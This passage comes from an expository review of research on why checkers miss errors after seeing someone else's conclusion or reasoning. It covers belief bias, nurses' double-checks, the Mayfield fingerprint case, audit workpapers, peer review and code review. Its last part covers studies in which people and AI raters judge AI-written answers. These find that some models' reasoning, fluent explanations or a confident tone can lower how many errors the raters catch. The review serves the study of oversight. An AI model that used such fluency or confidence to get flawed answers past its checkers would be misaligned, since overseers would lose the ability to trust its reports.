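| Third experiment (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students caught 92% of the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions but 8% of those with believable ones. They accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises. Results were less extreme in the later experiments, but students still caught only about a third of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, even though those in the third experiment were told twice to answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically.

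The invalid arguments had the same logical form in both conditions, so the difficulty of the logic can't explain the difference. Students rejected more valid arguments when they disbelieved the conclusion, between 38% and 54% of them, but they also distinguished better between valid and invalid ones, so they weren't simply being stricter. In the second experiment, for example, validity raised acceptance by 49 percentage points for unbelievable conclusions and by 20 for believable ones. Such gaps are hard to compare when acceptance is already near 100% and can't rise much, but the high rate of false acceptances is clear without the comparison. In a larger and more recent experiment with 157 people, *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) again found that people were slower and less accurate when belief and logic conflicted.

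The bias came from what students already believed, not from anything persuasive in the passage. This suggests that a verifier is most at risk of missing an error when the final answer looks right, for example when a sum is about the expected size or everyone already thinks a theorem is true.

Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, set out two explanations for belief bias. In the first, "selective scrutiny", people examine the logic only if they don't believe the conclusion. In the second, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, so when the premises neither prove it nor rule it out, they judge it by whether it is believable.

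Evans and colleagues had some students think aloud, which provides a partial test. If selective scrutiny fully explained the results, students should have stopped at the conclusion far more often when they believed it. They mentioned only the conclusion in 43% of the problems with believable conclusions and 38% of those with unbelievable ones, a difference too small to account for the results. The second explanation is worrying for anyone who checks proofs, because a gap in a proof is often a statement that is compatible with everything before it but that nobody has yet established.

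The recordings also show the order in which students worked. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, 54% of students who went from the premises to the conclusion wrongly accepted it, compared with 73% of those who mentioned only the conclusion and 78% of those who started with the conclusion and then turned to the premises. Going back to the premises afterwards apparently didn't help. But students chose their own order, and better reasoners may have been more likely to start with the premises, so these figures don't prove that telling verifiers to start there would make them more accurate.

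### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, found evidence that a second reader is useful, though the results above might suggest otherwise. They tricked people into judging their own arguments. In their online study, 237 people solved five logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. Each problem then appeared again, with a reminder of the participant's own answer and an answer and explanation from someone else. Participants could then change their answers.

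In one of the five problems, the researchers falsely told participants that they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and explanation as another person's. When the researchers revealed the trick at the end, 53% of participants said that they had noticed it, and the main analysis left them out. A second experiment with 174 people used the same trick, and 46% noticed.

| Participants who did not notice the trick | First experiment | Second experiment |
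|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was right | 41% | 43% |
| Had the right answer before the trick | 41% | 43% |
| Had the right answer after the trick | 62% | 64% |

More than half of the participants rejected an explanation they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected about four in ten of their own right answers, but they rejected wrong answers more often, which raised the share who ended up with the right answer by about 21 percentage points.

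The second experiment also measured how critical people were while writing. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then wrote a justification and could revise the answer. On the problem that the researchers later manipulated, most people kept their first answer, and they were no more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Writing an argument did not help them filter out mistakes, but reading the same argument presented as a stranger's did. Trouche and colleagues call this pattern "selective laziness".

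The trick made participants think both that a stranger had written the argument and that their own answer had been different. Disagreement alone might have made them more critical, as it seems to have done for the students who disbelieved a conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe another experiment in which people evaluated equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted. The source did not seem to affect their evaluations, which also suggests that who wrote an argument matters less than whether the reader agrees with it.

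If so, a checker who reads a solution without having their own answer gets only part of the advantage. A checker who has already reached a different answer has a reason to look for the flaw, but one who has made the same mistake as the solver will agree with the conclusion and probably read the argument leniently.

In the first experiment, 64% of participants who had solved the manipulated problem correctly noticed the trick, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong. Those who did not notice were therefore more likely than the full group to have been wrong to begin with, so the size of the improvement might not carry over to people in general.

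### Considering the opposite

If agreement makes people careless, it may help to have them imagine disagreeing. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 150 participants. In the first, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read research on whether it deters murder. People usually find more fault with research that contradicts their view, so some participants were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Others were told only to be fair and unbiased. The second experiment looked at which questions people choose to ask when testing an impression of someone's personality. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be fair did.

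The same approach weakens anchoring. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to estimate the value of a used car after hearing a suggested price. Experts who first listed arguments against that price were less affected by it. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and the opposing arguments added together, so the arguments offset the anchor's effect but did not remove it. The researchers had predicted the benefit from the selective accessibility account, which has since lost support, but the instruction could still work for some other reason.

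A verifier could adapt the question that Lord and colleagues used by asking of each step, "Would I accept this if it led to an answer I found implausible?" That might reduce the influence of a believable conclusion. We can't tell from either set of experiments how many more errors the question would catch, or whether people who look for reasons against a solution would also reject more correct ones. This is because participants gave opinions about capital punishment research or guessed a car's value, and neither task involves a worked solution that is either right or wrong.

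## Studies of professional checking in hospitals, forensic laboratories, audits and journals

Many professions require a second person to check important work before anyone relies on it. A nurse checks a syringe another nurse prepared, a second examiner checks a fingerprint match, and a manager reviews a junior auditor's file. These checkers are trained and experienced, and their mistakes can injure a patient or put an innocent person in jail. They are harder to study than students in a laboratory, because researchers rarely know how many errors there were before the check. Few studies compare checkers who saw a colleague's conclusion or reasoning with checkers who didn't, so most can't separate the colleague's influence from other causes of missed errors.

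### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals distinguish between two kinds of double-check. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the patient's chart without hearing what the first nurse found. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second part of the answer, such as the drug or the dose. Safety organizations recommend independent checks because a nurse who hears the expected result may simply confirm it.

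In 2016, seven observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children at a hospital in Sydney. They recorded what each child received and how a second nurse checked it, but they did not see the medication charts. Later, a reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared these records with the charts. The reviewer counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing, as an error.

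Hospital policy required an independent check for about two-thirds of the doses. Under the policy, nurses were not supposed to share details beforehand, and a flow chart showed each nurse's role. The nurses nearly always did a check, but it was almost never independent.

| | Check required | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
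| Primed check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses with a full check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |

When policy required a check, doses with a full check had as many errors as doses without one. After the researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and wards, a full check was associated with 11% lower odds of an error. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the checks may have helped a little or not at all.

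This result does not show whether hearing the expected answer ruins a check. The study included only 43 independent checks, too few to analyze separately, so the researchers pooled them with the primed ones. They were in effect comparing primed checks with no full check, and could not tell whether independent checks would have caught more errors. Priming may have been the problem, but a nurse who does the same check many times a day may also stop paying attention, or each nurse may rely on the other to be careful. Both nurses may also have shared a habit that broke the rules, such as injecting a drug faster than the manufacturer advises, and seen nothing wrong with it.

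When the check was optional, the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower for doses that had a full check. Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so a primed check may still be useful when a nurse has a reason to ask for it. But the nurses chose which doses to check. They were more likely to ask for a check if they had less than two years' experience, and less likely if they were doing something else at the same time. A nurse who stops to ask for a check may also prepare the dose more carefully, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

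A simulation with planted errors avoided this problem by assigning nurses at random to work with or without a double-check. Seven of the 21 pairs who double-checked caught a planted error that only two of the 22 in the other group caught. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance, and most missed the error in both groups. In some pairs, the second nurse talked the first out of a correct suspicion, which is a different danger from priming.

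Other studies do little to settle whether priming matters. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies of widely varying quality, only three of which randomized nurses. Many studies of double-checking don't record whether the checks were independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses skip checks, notes that a second nurse's signature doesn't show that the nurse checked independently. The reasons it lists for skipping checks include interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague. In Sydney the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

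### The Mayfield fingerprint error

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help identifying it. An FBI computer search of millions of stored prints returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner compared them with the print from the bag and decided the print was that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit reviewed it and agreed.

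The FBI arrested Mayfield in May. He denied that the print was his, so a court appointed an outside expert, who also concluded that it was his. On the day the expert reported, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, examines how four experienced examiners accepted the wrong match.

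The case is unusual because investigators eventually learned who had left the print and could compare all three prints. In the chapter *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the office reviewed the 15 features (places where a skin ridge ends or splits in two) that the first examiner had charted as agreeing with Mayfield's print. Ten of them matched real features on Daoud's finger, which happened to lie in nearly the same arrangement as features on Mayfield's. The office found no earlier report of more than eight or nine such features agreeing between two different people.

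The other five features did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurred spots in the print from the bag, and the examiners seem to have read them as features because Mayfield's print had features there. The first examiner had marked seven features for the computer search before seeing any candidates, and none of these five was among them. The office calls this circular reasoning, because Mayfield's print changed how the examiners read the print from the bag, and the changed reading then seemed to support a match with Mayfield.

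The examiners also explained away differences. The upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield's finger at all, so they decided it came from a separate touch, perhaps by someone else. Under FBI rules, a single difference without a valid explanation ruled out a match. Each explanation was plausible by itself, but the office concluded that the explanations together required too many coincidences.

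It is less clear why the second examiner repeated the first examiner's mistake. The second examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match, and a panel of fingerprint experts that the FBI convened afterward concluded that this knowledge had "tainted" the later examinations. The Office of the Inspector General was not convinced. The second examiner refused to be interviewed and had left no notes, which the FBI did not require. According to other witnesses, the second examiner had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on a digital copy, and did not depend on the first examiner for work or promotion. The head of the unit admitted that respect for the two examiners had biased the final review, but that review was not a formal verification and did not involve a full examination.

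The office concluded that there was not enough evidence to blame the verification procedure. It gave particular weight to the court's expert, who made the same mistake without having colleagues at the FBI. The expert's mistake is good evidence that pressure from colleagues was not a necessary cause, but weaker evidence against the influence of knowing the earlier conclusion, because the court had asked the expert to review the FBI's match. In a later talk, the expert recalled finding eight matching features and said that "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

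Any of the three explanations for a missed error could account for the verifier's mistake. The prints were unusually similar, which made the error hard to see. Examiners with the same training may have shared a blind spot, all giving too much weight to the number of matching features. Or the verifier may have read the blurred spots as features because a colleague had already declared a match. Before the error came to light, nobody tested these explanations by giving the two prints to comparable examiners who had never heard of the match.

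The Spanish police reported a negative result for Mayfield in April, even though they knew the FBI's answer and the first examiner had prepared a chart of the 15 features for them in March. The FBI responded that it was "absolutely confident" in the match before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed. By then the FBI examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case. One of them admitted that they might have looked again more skeptically if the suspect had seemed less likely to be guilty. This resembles the laboratory finding that people examine an argument less critically when they find its conclusion believable.

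The case also shows that the way an answer was found can affect how hard it is to check. The computer search returns the prints most similar to the one from the crime scene. If the right person is not in the database, it returns the wrong people whose prints are most likely to confuse an examiner. A member of the expert panel who had spent 14 years on a certification board remembered 25 to 30 mistaken matches, and all but one involved a candidate from a computer search.

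### Blind verification and whether it helps

FBI examiners told the Inspector General's investigators that verifiers almost never refused to confirm a match. The head of the unit had not needed to resolve any disagreements since 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. Verifiers may have approved whatever they received, or the first examiners may have been right nearly every time. To find out how many errors verifiers catch, a laboratory has to give them some matches that it knows are wrong.

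An FBI review team proposed a similar method, in which one verification in each case would be "blind", meaning that the verifier would not know the first examiner's conclusion. The verifier would receive the real pair of prints together with decoys, and in up to 10% of these packages the prints that seemed to match would come from different people. The Office of the Inspector General supported the idea but noted that verifiers could tell which verification was the blind one and might be careful only with that one. It recommended hiding false matches in a small percentage of all verifications, and having someone other than the first examiner choose them. One of its consultants doubted that the FBI could find enough decoys as misleading as Mayfield's print.

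The office also wanted examiners to record what they saw in a crime-scene print before looking at any suspect's print. This protects against circular reasoning that blind verification alone does not prevent, because a verifier who doesn't know about the first match can still look at a suspect's clear print and then "find" the same features in a blurred one. The follow-up report, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), says that the FBI had by then made this order compulsory, partly because of the Mayfield case, and had revised its procedures for blind verification.

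The FBI had already used blind re-examination on a small scale. After the error, it took 16 earlier matches made from digital images found through a computer search and gave them to examiners who did not know the original conclusions. All 16 held up, but a sample this small can't rule out a substantial error rate. If one in ten such matches were wrong, a sample of 16 would still have almost a one-in-five chance of containing no errors. The results also can't show whether blind examiners catch more errors than informed ones, because the sample apparently contained none.

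A 2009 experiment tested whether knowing a colleague's conclusion misleads fingerprint specialists. The researchers asked three groups of specialists to verify comparisons. One group received no background information, and another received a report suggesting the conclusions. An internationally recognized expert presented the comparisons to the third group as his own casework and gave his conclusions. If experts defer to authority, the third group should have made the most mistakes.

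Specialists who had seen suggested conclusions gave fewer definite answers and made fewer errors than those who had seen none. When the researchers ran a similar experiment with laypeople, the suggestions had a stronger effect and pushed people toward wrong answers. Training may therefore make a checker more cautious about someone else's conclusion, although this caution is a drawback if the checker also declines to confirm correct matches.

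This experiment isolates the effect of seeing a conclusion much better than the Mayfield case does, but it does not test the effect of seeing detailed reasoning, because the specialists received conclusions and case information but no step-by-step argument. Specialists may also be more suspicious in an experiment than in routine work, where a colleague's match is nearly always right. *A Biased Opinion*, a review of other research on fingerprint examiners, is less reassuring. It concludes that irrelevant information can bias every stage of an examination, and notes that examiners are especially vulnerable because the procedure is loosely defined and comparisons can be very difficult.

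This evidence supports blind verification mainly as a precaution with little downside. It removes one possible source of error without hiding anything the verifier needs, since both prints remain in view. It also lets a laboratory use decoys to measure how often its verifiers catch errors. None of these studies shows that blind verification would have prevented the Mayfield error, and a blind verifier would also have seen the ten features that did look alike.

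### Auditors who expect persuasive writing

Fingerprint examiners often report only a conclusion, but auditors also write out their reasons. An auditor who examines part of a company's accounts records the evidence and conclusion in "workpapers", which a more senior auditor then reviews. Researchers call it "stylization" when the auditor writes these up to suit or persuade the reviewer. For example, the auditor might describe the supporting evidence at length and mention the contrary evidence only briefly.

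In an experiment published in 2001, auditors reviewed a memo about whether a client's largest customer would pay its debt. The preparer had concluded either that the customer would pay or that it would not. For each conclusion, some auditors read a neutral memo and others read a stylized one, which emphasized the evidence for the conclusion and played down the evidence against it. Auditors who read the stylized memo relied less on the preparer's conclusion.

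Of the studies of professional checking described here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of persuasive writing, because it varied the presentation separately from the conclusion. Slanted writing made these reviewers more skeptical, the reverse of what inherited framing predicts, presumably because they noticed the slant. However, more skeptical reviewers may also accept fewer correct conclusions, so their skepticism doesn't show that they are better at catching errors.

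Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, studied what determines whether reviewers catch errors when a preparer may have stylized the work. They separated errors in the conclusion from errors in the documentation, which is useful because a file can contain every required document and still have the wrong conclusion. A reviewer who spends most of the available time on missing paperwork may do a thorough review without questioning the conclusion, such as whether a customer will pay.

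Reviewers at work may be less alert to slanted writing than those in the 2001 experiment. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) reports strong evidence that auditors stylized their own workpapers for the people above them, but weaker evidence that they realized their subordinates were doing the same. If auditors mostly notice stylization when it is obvious, a subtle version could still mislead them, and an experiment with an obviously slanted memo would not show this. The 2005 study also found that senior auditors and managers divided their time differently between forming an opinion and checking documentation.

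The required format of a write-up can also matter when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos*, compared supporting, balanced and component memos using a case based on a real company that had experienced fraud. They found that the type of memo could affect auditors' judgments. A firm could therefore change its template instead of relying on reviewers to resist persuasion. But writing a different memo can lead the preparer to a different conclusion, so a better final judgment doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer read more critically.

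### Planted errors in journal submissions

Journal referees also read a complete argument before judging it, and they miss a large share of its errors. In a 1998 trial by Godlee and colleagues, the *British Medical Journal* sent reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses. On average, reviewers commented on two of them. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports helped. Schroter and colleagues reported in 2008 that reviewers for the same journal found fewer than three of nine major planted errors in a typical paper, and that a short training program made little difference.

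These catch rates, between about a quarter and a third, are a warning against assuming that expert review finds most mistakes. They are not evidence that the papers persuaded the reviewers, because every reviewer read the full paper and nobody knows how many of the same flaws they would have found in a bare description of the methods and data. Reviewers may have lacked the statistical knowledge to see a flaw, or read quickly because the work was unpaid. Some may have noticed a weakness but not thought it worth mentioning, especially if they had already found a reason to reject the paper.

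The trial that hid authors' names included a proper comparison, but only of the effect of the argument's source. It suggests that deference to well-known authors was not why reviewers missed errors. To test whether the argument itself misled them, a study would have to give different reviewers different versions of the text with the same flaws.

### Earlier comments in code review

Software developers usually review each other's changes in a shared tool that shows them earlier reviewers' comments. Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether an earlier comment narrows what the next reviewer looks for. They asked 85 developers, most of them experienced professionals, to review one of two short programs. Each program contained three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer,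 pointing out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers counted how many developers found the other two bugs.

In the first program, the comment was about a crash that happens when the program receives an empty value as input. Reviewers seldom look for this because they assume another part of the software has already checked the input. In the second program, the comment was about a logic error that gives the wrong result in an unusual case, which reviewers normally look for.

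| Bug still to find | Found by those who saw the comment | Found by those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| First program, same type as the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First program, different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second program, same type as the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second program, different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

A comment about the rarely considered bug made reviewers about five times as likely to find another bug of the same kind. None of the other differences was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments are helpful reminders and do not distract reviewers from other bugs, so teams have no reason to hide them.

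The first half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for one kind of bug, but the second half is less certain because the groups were small. In both programs, reviewers who had seen a comment found the different type of bug somewhat less often. For the first program, if we assume the other group's true catch rate was 82%, the researchers' 95% confidence interval puts the rate with the comment anywhere from about 30% to about 90%. They argue that even a larger study would probably find only a trivial effect, but a real drop from 82% to 67% would matter to a team that relies on these reviews.

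Half of the reviewers who found the second logic bug after seeing the comment said it had influenced them extremely, but the comment made no clear difference to how many reviewers found that bug. Asking checkers whether a colleague's remarks affected them is therefore a poor substitute for comparing them with checkers who saw no remarks.

This experiment isolates the effect of seeing an earlier reviewer's comment, because the developers were randomly assigned to see one or not. But the comment correctly warned that something was wrong, whereas a solver's reasoning usually implies that everything is right. A warning and a reassurance could have opposite effects on how hard a reviewer looks.

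The developers did get some reassurance from the tests that came with each program, which are short pieces of code that check whether it gives the right results. Some of the developers who missed a logic bug said afterward that they had assumed the tests covered every unusual case, or that the tests had led them to overlook the bug. This is how inherited framing would look in code review, with the reviewer relying on the author's choice of tests to decide which cases need no further thought. But people are not always right about why they missed something, and every developer in the experiment saw the tests. Hiding the tests from half of them would have shown how many bugs they missed because of the tests.

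## Experiments in which people check AI-written solutions

AI-written solutions suit this research better than audit memos or fingerprint files because researchers can choose problems with known answers, collect many wrong solutions, and show the answer without the reasoning. Zhu and colleagues compare readers' judgments with and without a model's reasoning to measure whether the reasoning helps readers tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

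### A score for whether reasoning helps

Zhu and colleagues sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is correct and whether the rater judged it correctly from the answer alone. Within each group they calculate how often the rater's verdict is right once the reasoning is in view. Their score, v_bal, is the average of the four shares:

v_bal = (still caught + newly caught + still accepted + newly accepted) / 4

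"Still caught" is the share of wrong answers that the rater caught from the answer alone and also catches with the reasoning. "Newly caught" is the share of previously missed wrong answers that the rater catches with the reasoning. The other two terms are defined the same way for correct answers.

In the earlier invented example, the verifier saw only the answers and caught 60 of the 100 wrong ones. Suppose the verifier also judges 100 correct answers the same way and accepts 80.

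| Group | Answers | Right verdicts with the reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, caught from the answer alone | 60 | 35 | 0.58 (still caught) |
| Wrong, missed from the answer alone | 40 | 23 | 0.58 (newly caught) |
| Correct, accepted from the answer alone | 80 | 76 | 0.95 (still accepted) |
| Correct, rejected from the answer alone | 20 | 15 | 0.75 (newly accepted) |

The average is 0.71. Each group has equal weight, so a model that is usually right cannot get a high score from its correct answers alone.

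A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, but raters can reach it in very different ways. A rater who ignores the reasoning and repeats every earlier verdict scores 1, 0, 1 and 0 in the four groups. A rater who accepts everything after reading the reasoning scores 0, 0, 1 and 1. Both average 0.5, but only the second misses every error, so the separate shares matter more than the average. The "still caught" share is the most relevant to inherited framing because it falls when reading the reasoning leads a rater to accept a solution they had correctly rejected, although it also falls when verdicts vary by chance.

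### Students judging mathematics answers

For their human study, Zhu and colleagues chose 40 AI-written answers, half of them wrong, to problems at about the level of American high-school mathematics competitions. Nineteen university students each judged eight answers with the reasoning and eight without it, in alternating order. They had up to four minutes per answer, could not use scratch paper or a calculator, and earned more for higher accuracy.

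The students' accuracy was 0.836 when they saw only the answer and 0.809 when they also saw the reasoning, a difference of four judgments out of 152 in each setting. If we treat the judgments as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of showing the reasoning runs from a drop of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 6. The study therefore rules out a very large average effect in students like these, but otherwise provides little evidence about whether reasoning harms human checkers.

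The students may also have been unusually hard to mislead. To qualify, they had to judge six AI-written solutions with the reasoning shown and get at least five right, which probably excluded many people who are misled by such reasoning. Zhu and colleagues report the students' overall accuracy but not their catch rate, so we can't tell whether the reasoning made them miss more errors or reject more correct answers.

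Three small AI models judged the same 40 answers. When they had to reply immediately, they were right 55.0% of the time if they saw only the answer and 84.8% of the time if they also saw the solver's reasoning. When they could reason before replying, they were right 85.0% of the time from the answer alone. Seeing the solver's reasoning therefore helped them about as much as doing their own reasoning. It may have added little for the students because they were already working the problems out.

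### More accurate models, harder errors

Zhu and colleagues then used these AI raters in place of people to score the reasoning of seven models. The raters' agreement with the students was about halfway between chance and perfect, so the raters are a rough substitute. More accurate models tended to get lower scores, mainly because the raters caught fewer of these models' wrong answers. The table shows the results on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.

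| Model | Accuracy | v_bal | Wrong answers still caught | Wrong answers newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 0.654 | 84.4% | 47.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.629 | 65.7% | 32.9% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 62.8% | 0.648 | 83.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3 | 71.2% | 0.639 | 56.8% | 42.6% |
| Grok-4 | 71.6% | 0.539 | 19.8% | 7.3% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77.1% | 0.590 | 35.3% | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 0.563 | 27.5% | 5.2% |

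After reading Grok-4's reasoning, the raters caught only a fifth of the wrong answers they had caught without seeing it. For OLMo2-7B, a much weaker model, they still caught more than four-fifths.

The models' wrong answers differed, so this result may not be due to inherited framing, even though it looks that way. A stronger model gets the easy questions right, so its errors are on harder questions and are probably harder to catch. Some may be correct, if the answer key is wrong. The raters were also able to think before judging an answer alone, but not when they saw the reasoning. Being unable to think first would hurt them most on hard questions. A fairer test would have a strong and a weak model each write reasoning for the same wrong answer.

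In mathematics, the pattern is also based on very few errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered 98.5% of 200 competition problems correctly, leaving about three wrong answers to score. Llama4-Maverick does not fit the pattern on those problems, with 90.3% accuracy and the best score of the seven models, 0.833.

Training may have a similar effect. In preference training, developers show a model pairs of responses and train it toward the preferred one. During this stage, Tulu3.1-8B's "newly caught" share on grade-school mathematics fell from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made the wrong solutions more fluent and so more convincing. But accuracy also rose from 66% to 82%, which roughly halved the number of wrong answers and probably removed the easier ones. The share partly recovered to 0.656 in the final model, and on MMLU it rose slightly during preference training.

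### Explanations for people who don't know the answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations affect people who ask an AI model questions they could not answer themselves. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer, and the AI answers were right half the time. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

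| What people saw | Rejected wrong answers | Accepted correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 67.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 23.1% | 79.9% |

Adding an explanation lowered the catch rate by 4.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. People accepted 78.2% of wrong answers that came without an explanation (first row), so the explanations cannot have caused most of the misses. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, and most of the wrong answers seem to have matched what people already believed.

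Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was "yes", but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, making Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not insert the contradictions deliberately, though, so these three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

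Sources raised the catch rate by 10 percentage points when there was no explanation, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. Those who did click rejected 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when people had links but didn't click, but they may already have been more careful.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar comparison using much harder mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, most of whom could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five versions, and each person judged four wrong and four correct answers.

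| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.8% | 60.4% |
| Answer and full chain of thought | 46.0% | 75.0% |
| Answer and summary of the chain of thought | 49.0% | 66.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 53.1% | 67.7% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, seeing the model's chain of thought raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points but barely changed the share of wrong answers people caught. The paper concludes that the chain of thought makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, but its figures support this only for correct answers. People caught fewer wrong answers when shown the one-sided argument, and more when arguments against the answer were added, but with about 100 judgments of wrong answers per version, chance could explain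 either difference.

Both experiments separate the effect of an explanation from the difficulty of the question, but they show only the net effect, in which harm to some people can cancel out help to others.

Whether people found the reasoning helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When participants who saw the full chain of thought found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgments were right.

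### Errors inside the reasoning

A solution can also reach a reasonable conclusion through a faulty step, and checking only the answer cannot find such errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often people notice these errors by planting them in an AI model's reasoning about everyday moral situations. The model judged each situation, presented as a picture and a short text, "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

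The researchers began with step-by-step reasoning that two annotators had checked for errors. They left some of it intact and edited the rest to remove an important step, add a contradiction or invent a detail not in the picture or text. They also varied the tone independently of the errors, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" for a hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" for a confident one. Each of 800 online workers read one example and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

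| Reasoning | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People overlooked about 60% of the missing steps, compared with about a third of the contradictions and invented details. A contradiction is visible on the page, but to notice a missing step the reader has to work out what should have been there. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Missing steps were the most common flaw Park and colleagues found when they examined reasoning from six AI models in which no errors had been planted.

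The same six models also had the most trouble with missing steps when they acted as checkers. When they were asked only to find errors, the detection rate was 31%. Listing the possible error types raised it to 79%, and asking directly for missing steps raised it to 90%, but with that direct request the models also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning. Much of the original failure therefore came from not looking for missing steps rather than from being unable to recognize them.

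People reported an error less often when the tone was confident (40.5% of the time) than when it was neutral (47.0%) or hedged (50.4%). The researchers assigned the tone at random, so the wording must have caused the difference. But these rates seem to include reasoning without planted errors, since they average about 46%, well below the 58% average for the three kinds of error. A confident tone may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections.

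Workers also rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. Workers who gave higher ratings were less likely to have reported an error. One explanation is that people judge the system by its verdict and read the reasoning less critically when they like the conclusion, much as students in the belief-bias experiments accepted bad arguments for believable conclusions. But the workers answered the question about errors first, so finding an error could equally have lowered their agreement and trust. Park and colleagues say their results don't show that agreement makes people less attentive.

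This study cannot show how often reasoning hides an error that people would otherwise catch, because the errors existed only in the reasoning and people could not judge them without reading it. But it shows that the kind of error and the tone both matter, which is useful for designing reviewers' checklists.

The layout of the reasoning may also affect how well people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5 solutions in six formats, some with planted errors. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at noticing and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also reported errors in correct solutions more often when using the formats they preferred. However, GPT-5 wrote a separate solution for each format, so the wording and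 steps differed as well as the layout.

### Highlighted reasoning

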